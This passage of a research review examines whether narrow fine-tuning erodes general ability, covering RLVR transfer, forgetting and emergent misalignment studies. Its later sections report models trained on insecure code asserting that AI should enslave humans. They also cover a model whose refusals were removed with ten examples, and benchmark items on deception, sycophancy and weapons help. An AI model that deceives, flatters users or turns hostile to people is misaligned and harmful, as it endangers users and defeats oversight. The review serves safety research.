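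Breadth mattered more in visual reasoning. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared training on one of six categories of problem with training on all six, using equal compute. Training on one category often lowered scores in others, while training on the mixture raised the average score in every category. The model's style of reasoning also depended on which single category it was trained on. Science and mathematics problems made it go back over its work more often, while locating objects in pictures made it search directly and reflect less.

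With the same amount of training, a model trained on a mixture of subjects usually performs more evenly across them than a model trained on one subject, which may or may not be better at that subject. None of these studies varied the goal while keeping the problems the same, so the advantage of mixtures is evidence that varied practice helps, but little evidence about varied goals.

### Does reinforcement create ability or bring it out?

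Cheng and colleagues describe findings by other researchers which suggest that RLVR mostly brings out what a model could already do. Shao and colleagues improved models' performance in mathematics with random or even wrong rewards. Other groups got large gains from a single training example, or with no marked answers. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the ability behind any gain from it must have come from elsewhere, most likely pre-training.

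These effects are strong in Qwen models and much weaker in some others, and nearly all the transfer studies used Qwen models. In one of the few comparisons, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of about the same size on their mathematics problems. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points on an outside mathematics test, while the Llama model gained 1.1. Large transfer may therefore be partly specific to Qwen models.

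More evidence comes from letting a model try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Training can make a model more reliable on a single attempt while leaving it able to solve fewer problems. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its average score is 5% with one attempt and 96% with 64 attempts, if a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds. Training might raise its chance on one problem to 60% and lower it to zero on the other. The average score would then rise to 30% with one attempt but fall to 50% with 64.

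Yue and colleagues found that the advantage of RLVR disappears when $k$ is large, and concluded that current methods do not give models fundamentally new reasoning abilities. Cheng and colleagues reproduced the result with their 7B model on competition mathematics, where the original model caught up at 64 attempts. The trained 32B model, however, stayed ahead of the original throughout the range they tested. On a type of logic puzzle that is probably rare in pre-training data, both trained models solved problems that the originals failed to solve within the attempts allowed. Cheng and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that longer training led to strategies that the original model did not find even with extensive sampling.

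Pass@k can understate or overstate what a model can do. Raising the randomness of a trained model's answers improved its results at large $k$, so some of the apparent loss came from repetitive answers. A model that answers correctly once in a million attempts could pass the test if given enough of them, but nobody could rely on that ability. If training then made the correct answer reliable, whether training "created" the ability would depend partly on how we define the word.

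Yao and colleagues recorded which of 60 basic skills, such as running a set of tests or installing a package, their agent used on 589 tasks before and after reinforcement. Skills that had appeared together before mostly still did afterward (a correlation of 0.83), but the combination the agent used on any given task changed considerably (a correlation of 0.27). They conclude that reinforcement mainly teaches an agent when to use skills it already has. Their list of skills was fixed in advance, though, so they would have missed any skill outside it.

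Reinforcement learning may need to change a model only slightly. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained models with RLVR and then compressed what they had learned into tiny adjustments to the original weights. The compressed models kept 84 to 97% of the trained models' accuracy, with updates that were on average almost 15,000 times more compressible. Such small adjustments can't hold much new knowledge, which fits the view that most of the knowledge was already in the original model. The percentages include whatever accuracy the original model already had, so they overstate how much of the improvement survived.

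RLVR seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable in subjects that pre-training covers well. In less familiar subjects, it can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, probably by combining skills in new ways. RLVR therefore probably creates some new abilities, if new combinations of old skills count as new abilities.

### What this implies about narrow goals

Training a general model on a narrow reward does not necessarily make it less general. Training on one kind of problem often maintains or improves most other scores, and several of the losses trace to prompt layouts, the order of training, or rewards given for unfinished work. Developers can change each of these without changing the goal of getting the right answer.

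These models were already general before RLVR. The more RLVR relies on that existing ability, the less we can learn from its successes about what a narrow reward could produce from scratch. But those successes make the question less important in practice, because a developer who wanted a capable system with a narrow objective could pre-train it on varied text first and add the narrow reward afterwards.

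Such a system would still not have a narrow goal like a paperclip maximiser's. A model rewarded only for solving equations continues to take its task from the prompt, and these researchers measured what their models could do but did not test what they would pursue if left alone. The training runs were also short, often using a few thousand problems and a few hundred updates. A developer who tried to make one goal override every instruction would probably have to train for much longer, which could reduce the model's general ability far more.

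## Loss of general ability after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause much larger losses of general ability than the small ones in most RLVR studies. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 specialist models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. The specialists were much better at mathematics, programming or estimating the nutrients in a meal, but scored an average of 33.2 percentage points lower on tests of general ability. One nutrition model replied to the input "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate.

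*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. Narrow fine-tuning usually changes the goal, the examples and the way training updates the weights all at once, so forgetting alone doesn't show that narrow goals limit general capability. Most of the evidence so far suggests that the examples and the updates cause the loss.

### How new training overwrites old skills

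A neural network stores all its skills in one set of weights. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to reduce errors on the new examples. This training no longer penalizes errors on old tasks, so those errors can grow.

Take a network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output for the input $(x_1,x_2)$ is $ax_1+bx_2$. In the old task, the input $(1,1)$ should give 2, and the network has learned $a=1$ and $b=1$. In the new task, the input $(1,0)$ should give 3. The output for that input is just $a$, so training raises $a$ to 3 and leaves $b$ alone:

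| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new task only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on both tasks | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The two tasks don't conflict, since $a=3$ and $b=-1$ solve both. The network forgot the old task because training no longer included examples of it, which would have pushed $b$ down.

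### The same problems, two ways of training

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions through supervised fine-tuning, and another learned from its own solutions through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 53.8% with RLVR.

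The copies differed much more on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The average score on these tests was 45.7% before training. It fell to 21.1% in the copy given supervised training and rose to 53.2% in the copy given reinforcement learning. Both copies were trained on the same narrow subject, so the subject alone can't explain the fall.

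The supervised copy had apparently acquired habits that it applied everywhere. When asked to write a resignation email, it used words such as "wait" and "alternatively", as if it were checking a proof. Its response contained 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked lower, compared with 14 in the reinforcement copy's response.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, looked more closely at skills such as calculation, listing every case and recalling facts. Reinforcement learning left models with fairly balanced skills, while supervised training raised some skills and pushed others below their starting level. Both methods changed about 98% of the weights, by nearly the same total amount, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. This is only partly independent confirmation, because Huan and colleagues had trained the 14-billion-parameter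 models used in the study.

Supervised training on mathematics can make a model worse at other subjects without improving its mathematics. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct scored lower in all 14 subjects of a general knowledge test after training on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematical solutions. Its score fell by 12% in engineering and 0.9% in mathematics.

### How far the model moves

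Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor* of why reinforcement learning does less damage than supervised training. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

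Across both methods, the amount a model forgot depended on how far its answers to the new task had moved from those of the original model. The measure of that distance is the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer $y$. It is 0 if the two models agree on every probability, and large if the new model has almost ruled out answers that the old one often gave. The penalty in RLHF uses the same measure with the two models swapped.

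A small experiment with handwritten digits shows why equally good models can be at very different distances. Shown an even digit, the model could name any even digit and count as correct. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original model answers "4" with a probability of 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and "9" with 0.2. Fine-tuning can make it 99% accurate in more than one way:

| Model | "4" | "8" | "9" (wrong) | KL divergence from the original |
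|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Keeps the original balance of "4" and "8" | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Learned from labels that always said "8" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning tends to produce the model closer to the original. It can reward only answers that the model gives, and this model outputs "4" three times as often as "8", so reinforcement mostly strengthens "4". Supervised training pulls the model towards whatever answers are in the labels. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the policy closest to the original among all those that always succeed.

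In the real version of this experiment, the network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost. The KL divergence on digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the total change in the weights. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether forgetting depends on how far training moves a network from its original answers, or only on the training method. They calculated which correct labels would keep the network as close as possible to its original answers, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained network did about as well as reinforcement learning, so the source of the answers mattered more than the algorithm. They acknowledge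 that there is still no explanation for why a large move on one task should damage performance on another.

### A replication and its complications

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in other models and tasks. Their supervised models learned from correct answers written by a larger Llama model. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Trained on | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
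|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

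Reinforcement learning retained old abilities, and removing the penalty for drifting away from the starting model made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

But KL divergence predicted forgetting less well here, with a correlation of 0.52, so it explained only about 27% of the variation. A small Qwen model that learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers moved a third as far from its starting point as one that learned from the larger model's answers (a KL divergence of 3.0 against 9.2), yet it forgot slightly more (14.0 points against 11.9). Collecting answers once from the starting model was not enough to prevent forgetting. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data worked nearly as well as full reinforcement learning.

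Chen and colleagues investigated why fresh answers help by simulating supervised training and reinforcement learning, with bell curves representing old and new skills. When a single curve had to cover both, supervised training caused slightly less forgetting. When the model had a separate curve for each, reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact, while supervised training took probability away from the old one. A large language model has many skills, so it is probably more like the version with separate curves. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already did, so training on a very unfamiliar goal might still erode existing skills.

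### Smaller steps

The main exception to this account is *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), which argues that much of the forgetting came from how researchers had set up supervised training. The most important setting is the *learning rate*, which controls how far the weights move at each update. The *batch size* is the number of examples the procedure averages over before each update.

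When a Qwen model learned to use software tools in one test, lowering both settings reduced its score on the new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of old ability. Joshi and colleagues also repeated the worst case in the table above, in which a Llama model lost 38.5 points while learning general knowledge. With other settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task, and the model lost essentially none of its old ability.

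Chen and colleagues had already tried a lower learning rate, which reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task. The later result suggests that they hadn't searched widely enough. Learning rates may also explain part of the gap that Huan and colleagues found. Bai and colleagues describe a version of Huan and colleagues' recipe in which the rate for supervised training was fifty times the rate for reinforcement learning, though the same rate can have different effects under the two methods.

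Careful settings didn't always close the gap. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised training with *self-distillation*, in which a copy of the model that can see the example answer corrects the model's own attempts. On chemistry questions, both methods gained about 35 points while losing at most 3 points of old ability. On questions from the American bar exam, with the same limit on lost ability, supervised training gained only 7.3 points, while self-distillation gained 18.5. Learning from the model's own attempts still helped when the new task was harder to learn without damage. But self-distillation also caused severe forgetting at high learning rates.

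### Whether the ability is gone

A model that fails an old task may have lost the knowledge it needs or may only have stopped using it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) opens with a case in which ten examples taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. This training cut its safety score, the share of harmful requests it refused, from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. Ten refusals could hardly have taught the model from scratch what counts as harmful, so it must have kept most of that knowledge.

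Relearning is weak evidence that a model kept its knowledge if the retraining supplies the missing facts. To rule this out, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and other details. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training updates, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

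The researchers retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half, whose details were not in the retraining data. It answered about 96% correctly, even after all the training on new people. Nearly all the facts were still in the weights, and the model had lost only its ability to retrieve them to answer questions.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that such a loss can reverse by itself. As a model learned new facts, its recall of old ones collapsed, recovered without any practice on them, and later declined permanently. They attribute the collapse to a shift that all the facts share, and the later decline to slow damage to individual facts. In a pre-trained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

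Longer narrow training makes lost abilities harder to recover. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that never used some of its rules. The longer this second stage lasted, the more updates the networks needed to start using the missing rules again. For the simplest rules, they needed more updates than a new network did, because they first had to undo what they had learned in the second stage. A developer who trained a model on one goal for a very long time couldn't count on restoring its other abilities quickly.

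The losses in ordinary fine-tuning also suggest that knowledge often survives. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, most of the decline was in tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a reply in a set format. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense were much steadier. But if users can't get the model to write a program they need, its general capability is still reduced until someone repairs the loss.

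### Preventing the loss

The most direct protection is *replay*, which mixes old material into the new training. In the network with two weights, it is what pushes $b$ down to −1. In general, the training objective becomes

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{old}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much errors on the old material count.

Developers often don't have a model's original training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave a small Llama chat model only the marker that begins a document, and it wrote text resembling its pre-training data, such as the opening of a medical paper. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalizing changes in its predictions for the generated text. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting. Training the model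 to predict another developer's pre-training text made forgetting worse, probably because that text was new to the model.

Replay, or mixing earlier training data into fine-tuning, can't help a network that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per weight, after which it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model with spare capacity improved at Spanish without that loss. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones with the same initial performance.

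The choice of which answers to replay also matters. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that has the current model answer some old prompts again and replays the answers that score well. Replaying the low-scoring answers was worse than ordinary replay, so answers weren't useful just because the model had produced them. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) similarly rewrites the new examples to resemble what the model would have produced. Supervised training on the rewritten examples often caused less forgetting than methods that learn from the model's own attempts.

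Another approach is to restrict which changes training can make. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to each table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a thickness of 16, the correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Biderman and colleagues reported their finding in the title of their paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, but in a later mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less and forgot more. Zheng and colleagues instead froze the lowest layers of the network, which raised accuracy on the old task after new training from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried without old data reached at most 22%.

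Developers can also keep the general model and use it alongside the specialist. Tang and colleagues had the specialist answer first, then gave its answer to the original model, which wrote the final reply. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which a small added network corrects a specialist whose weights stay frozen.

The changes below are percentage-point differences from the original model. The old ability is instruction following for the mathematics models and an average over nine kinds of test for the others.

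| Method | New skill | Gain in the new skill | Change in old ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with settings chosen for the new task only | Chemistry | +36.8 | −8.5 |
| Supervised, with settings chosen for both | Chemistry | +34.6 | −1.4 |
| Self-distillation, with settings chosen for both | Chemistry | +37.0 | −3.2 |
| Supervised, with settings chosen for both | Bar exam | +23.3 | −9.9 |
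| Self-distillation, with settings chosen for both | Bar exam | +26.7 | −5.4 |
| Specialist alone | Competition mathematics | +44.7 | −18.6 |
| Original model that reads the specialist's answer | Competition mathematics | +42.5 | −1.5 |

Replay widens the training objective, because the model must preserve its old predictions while learning the new task. But a developer can add this requirement during training without giving the finished system another goal to pursue, just as an agent can learn to predict its surroundings while acting only to get reward.

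### Goal, data or method

Several of these experiments held enough constant to separate the possible causes:

| What differed | What stayed the same | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| The method, and who wrote the solutions (Huan and colleagues) | Starting model and mathematics problems | An average of 21.1% with supervised training, 53.2% with reinforcement |
| Which correct labels the network learned from (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Starting network, images and supervised method | Least forgetting with the labels closest to its original answers |
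| Learning rate and batch size (Joshi and colleagues) | Starting model, examples and supervised method | 9.27 points more old ability with smaller settings |

In each of these comparisons, models trained on the same narrow task, but some kept their other abilities and others lost them. The loss therefore depended heavily on the training answers and the size of the updates.

The scoring rule can also matter. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, a model first learned by imitation to produce counterexamples, which are cases that show a mathematical statement to be false. Every statement in its training was false. The model recognised 27% of true theorems as true before this training and none afterwards, because it had learned to offer a counterexample to everything. This happened even though the researchers used LoRA. When a prompt asked directly whether the theorem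 was true, the trained model still recognised 21%, so some of the loss depended on the prompt's wording.

The researchers then trained that model further with reinforcement learning, again using only false statements. One version earned an all-or-nothing reward for contradicting the false statement's conclusion, whether or not its answer met the statement's conditions. The other also earned partial credit for each condition its answer met. Both could then produce counterexamples to half of the held-out false statements, but the all-or-nothing version recognised 65% of true theorems and the partial-credit version 34%.

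The paper attributes this gap to the partial credit. The same scoring rule also penalised the model for saying that no counterexample existed, which is the correct response to a true theorem, and this penalty may have contributed. Narrowness can't account for the 31-point difference, because the two rewards were about equally narrow and the training statements were equally one-sided. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward became better than the original at recognising true theorems, although it hadn't been trained on any.

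None of these experiments widened the goal while keeping the examples and the updates the same. That comparison would show how much general ability a model loses because of the narrow goal alone.

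## Emergent misalignment and its effect on ability

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave harmfully in cases its training never covered. "Misaligned" here means contrary to what developers and users intend. The habit of offering a counterexample to everything spread in the same way, but over a much smaller range of subjects. Researchers can therefore use emergent misalignment to test whether a model's behavior can change greatly while its ability stays the same.

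### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice in response to harmless requests.

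To measure the effect, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and collected many answers to each. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 when fine-tuned.

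Three control models helped to narrow down the cause:

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in answer to ordinary requests | Harmful answers on many subjects |
| Secure code in answer to the same kind of request | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The model complies with harmful requests but does not show the same broad misalignment |

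The same flawed code had different effects depending on what the user had asked for, so the code alone cannot explain the result. The model still usually refused bad requests, so a greater willingness to obey them does not explain it either.

Betley and colleagues also found the effect with a very different dataset. They told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed the instruction from the data. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on these lists gave misaligned answers, mainly when the test questions had the same layout as the training data. Similarly, the models trained on code gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in the form of a program.

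Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a critique of the field's standards of evidence, that the 2025 version of the study included standard benchmarks and that scores did not drop much. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues told a referee that their models had no noticeable loss of ability or knowledge, and that the models used what they knew to give the most harmful answer. The judged answers only weakly support the claim that ability was preserved, because the researchers had already discarded the incoherent ones.

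One of their other models did lose general ability. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had never learned to hold a conversation, on the same insecure code, and it then answered every question with a program. Training on secure code had the same effect, so the cause was the data's narrow format, not its harmful content.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

Some researchers think the model can already imitate a bad character before fine-tuning, because its training data includes a great deal of text by and about unpleasant people. On this view, training on insecure code strengthens that character, which then also affects answers to questions about marriage or money. As Betley and colleagues report, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened the pattern, and unrelated questions then activated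 it. Other teams reduced misalignment by suppressing such patterns, which is better evidence than a correlation. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that "persona" may be more a high-level description than a mechanism.

Another explanation is that the model infers a malicious intention from the training data and generalises it. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* calls this the best current explanation. Someone who adds a security flaw to a beginner's program without saying so probably means harm, while someone who supplies the same code for a class does not. Inferring this takes some skill, which would explain why the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost absent in GPT-4o-mini. A referee replied in the *Peer Review File* that the mention of a class might just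 be a strong harmless cue that stops the misalignment from spreading, without any inference about motives.

Fine-tuning on data that shows no bad intent can also produce some misalignment, which this account doesn't easily explain. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art and, separately, on crude toilet-themed answers. Of the resulting models' coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively counted as misaligned. Zhang and colleagues used real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most heavily downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most popular answers also caused some.

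A further account looks to the training process. Training on bad medical advice does not tell the model whether to give bad advice about medicine or about everything, because every example is medical. A toy model shows why the broad change may be easier to learn. Suppose the probability of a bad answer to a medical question is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+m-4)}}$$

where $s$ affects answers on every subject, $m$ affects only medical ones, and both start at 0. The model then gives bad answers 1.8% of the time. Training pushes equally on $s$ and $m$, since raising either one makes the bad medical answers in the data more likely. By the time the rate on medical questions is 98%, each has risen to 4. On other subjects $m$ plays no part, so the rate there is $1/(1+e^{0})$, or 50%. A purely medical fault would need $m$ to rise to 8 by itself while $s$ stayed at 0, which is a larger total change if we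 add up the squares (64 against 32).

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) studied this in real language models. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that training reaches the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues got similar results in their own experiments, where in most cases misalignment rose as the model fitted the narrow data more closely. They also varied how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but became less broadly misaligned, and found no meaningful exception to this pattern.

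Models can still learn to misbehave only when a cue is present. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice alone. Each training request ended with an instruction to put the reply between two markers. The models gave misaligned answers to 12% to 23% of test questions that included this instruction, but to at most 1% of those that didn't. The toy model would predict much more misalignment without the instruction, because no training example taught the models to behave well in its absence. Misalignment was less confined to the cue for financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned without it. So a broad change is often easier, but a conspicuous feature of the prompt can take over the role of $m$.

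Training may also undo some of the model's earlier safety training, a form of forgetting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that models with better conduct at the start declined more in conduct, as this explanation would suggest. But forgetting can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues produced misalignment in a base model, which had no safety training.

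These accounts are partly compatible. Training could change the model's persona, the implied intention could determine which persona it adopts, and the ease of broad changes could explain why that persona appears on every subject. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, observe that supporters of the different accounts have used different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test the accounts against one another.

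### Scoring conduct and ability separately

Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures conduct and ability before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets, which gave 104 models. The datasets included insecure code, wrong answers about law, finance or car repair, and examples of flattery. For twelve of the thirteen, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

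EMERGE has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad conduct:

- abusive content;
- hostility to humans;
- help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
- other dangerous content;
- deception;
- discrimination;
- false statements;
- sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

The researchers removed items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, because bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice is not a sign that misalignment has spread to other subjects. They measured ability with 500 multiple-choice science questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tasks that a program can check.

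Some kinds of bad conduct were common before fine-tuning and so had less room to increase. EMERGE therefore divides each increase by the room that was left, or *headroom*:

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)}$$

where $r_b(M)$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ in the original model and $r_b(M')$ is the rate after fine-tuning. Ministral-3-14B, a model from the French company Mistral, already gave deceptive answers to 57.8% of the deception items. Fine-tuning raised this by 27.3 percentage points on average, so the shift is about 0.273/0.422, or 0.65. (The published figure, an average of separate calculations, is 0.641.) Its hostility to humans rose by more, 46.2 points, but started at zero, so the shift is only 0.462. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model shows the behaviour every time.

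Averaged over all the datasets, the results were:

| Model | Overall shift in conduct | Change in ability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
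| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their earlier ability scores. Four of them, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B, behaved clearly worse than before. The other two provide little evidence about how misalignment affects ability, because their conduct hardly changed. One of these is Qwen3.8-27B, which may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method could adjust only part of the network.

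Across the eight models, a larger shift in conduct goes with a larger loss of ability, with a correlation of about −0.66. That correlation depends heavily on Ministral and weakens to about −0.24 without it. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability as Ministral, though its conduct shifted less than half as much.

Comparison with the control models gives a better estimate of how much the bad answers lowered ability. The controls learned from the same prompts under the same settings, and only the answers differed. Ability fell by 1.36 points on average in the models trained on bad answers and rose by 0.14 in the controls, so the bad answers lowered ability by about 1.5 points.

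Even some of that drop in scores may reflect a habit of answering wrongly rather than lost ability. Several of the datasets consist of wrong answers, and a model trained to answer wrongly will score badly on a knowledge test even if it is still able to answer correctly. Training on wrong mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 22.6 points but changed the other two scores by no more than a point. EMERGE leaves out such directly affected scores when it calculates the change in ability, but the habit could also spread to other subjects. After training on wrong legal answers, models lost 10.6 points on science questions and 5.6 on mathematics.

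Other datasets changed behavior more but reduced ability less. Training on sycophantic answers shifted behavior by 0.33 overall, more than twice the shift from wrong financial advice. Yet the sycophantic models gained 1.9 points in mathematics and 1.8 in following instructions, while the models trained on financial advice lost 4.6 and 0.8 points respectively. If bad behavior itself damaged ability, the sycophantic models should have lost more.

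The fall in coherence is a more serious loss. Qwen3-8B gained a point on the ability tests, but its share of coherent answers to the conduct questions fell by 26.5 points. A model that solves set problems but rambles in conversation has lost some general capability that the ability score doesn't measure. Incoherence was not closely tied to misconduct. Llama-3.3-70B had a larger shift in conduct than Qwen3-8B but less than half the fall in coherence. Domingues and colleagues treat the loss as a side effect of fine-tuning, but acknowledge that it affects the measurement, because EMERGE scores conduct only on coherent answers, which may be unrepresentative.

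### Misalignment or lost ability?

Conversely, lost ability can be mistaken for misconduct. A model that has forgotten a fact may state a falsehood, which a judge may then count as deception. Narrow fine-tuning is known to cause forgetting, and Gupta and colleagues argue that most studies have not ruled out this explanation. They also object that many studies used about fifty questions, and some fewer than ten, and that a common prompt for the judge begins with a stated worry that the model is harmful. When they re-scored one set of answers with different judges and cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

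EMERGE largely addresses whether forgetting could explain the results. Domingues and colleagues examined the four behaviours for which a wrong answer can count as misconduct: false statements, sycophancy, deception and discrimination. The average shift in these behaviours was 0.261 in the models trained on bad answers and −0.023 in the controls, although their ability differed by only 1.5 points. Across the fine-tuned models, lost ability correlated only weakly with misconduct for all four behaviours, with correlations of at most 0.27 in size.

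The ranking of the models was also robust. Two judges from different companies put the eight models in the same order. Across fifteen combinations of cut-off scores, only neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

The judges remain a weak point. Domingues and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with one human's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged about 0.6, but for deception it was 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Deception shifted most in nine of the thirteen datasets, so the largest effects are among the least certain.

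EMERGE also trained each model only once on each dataset, and chance can affect the results a good deal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so in only one run.

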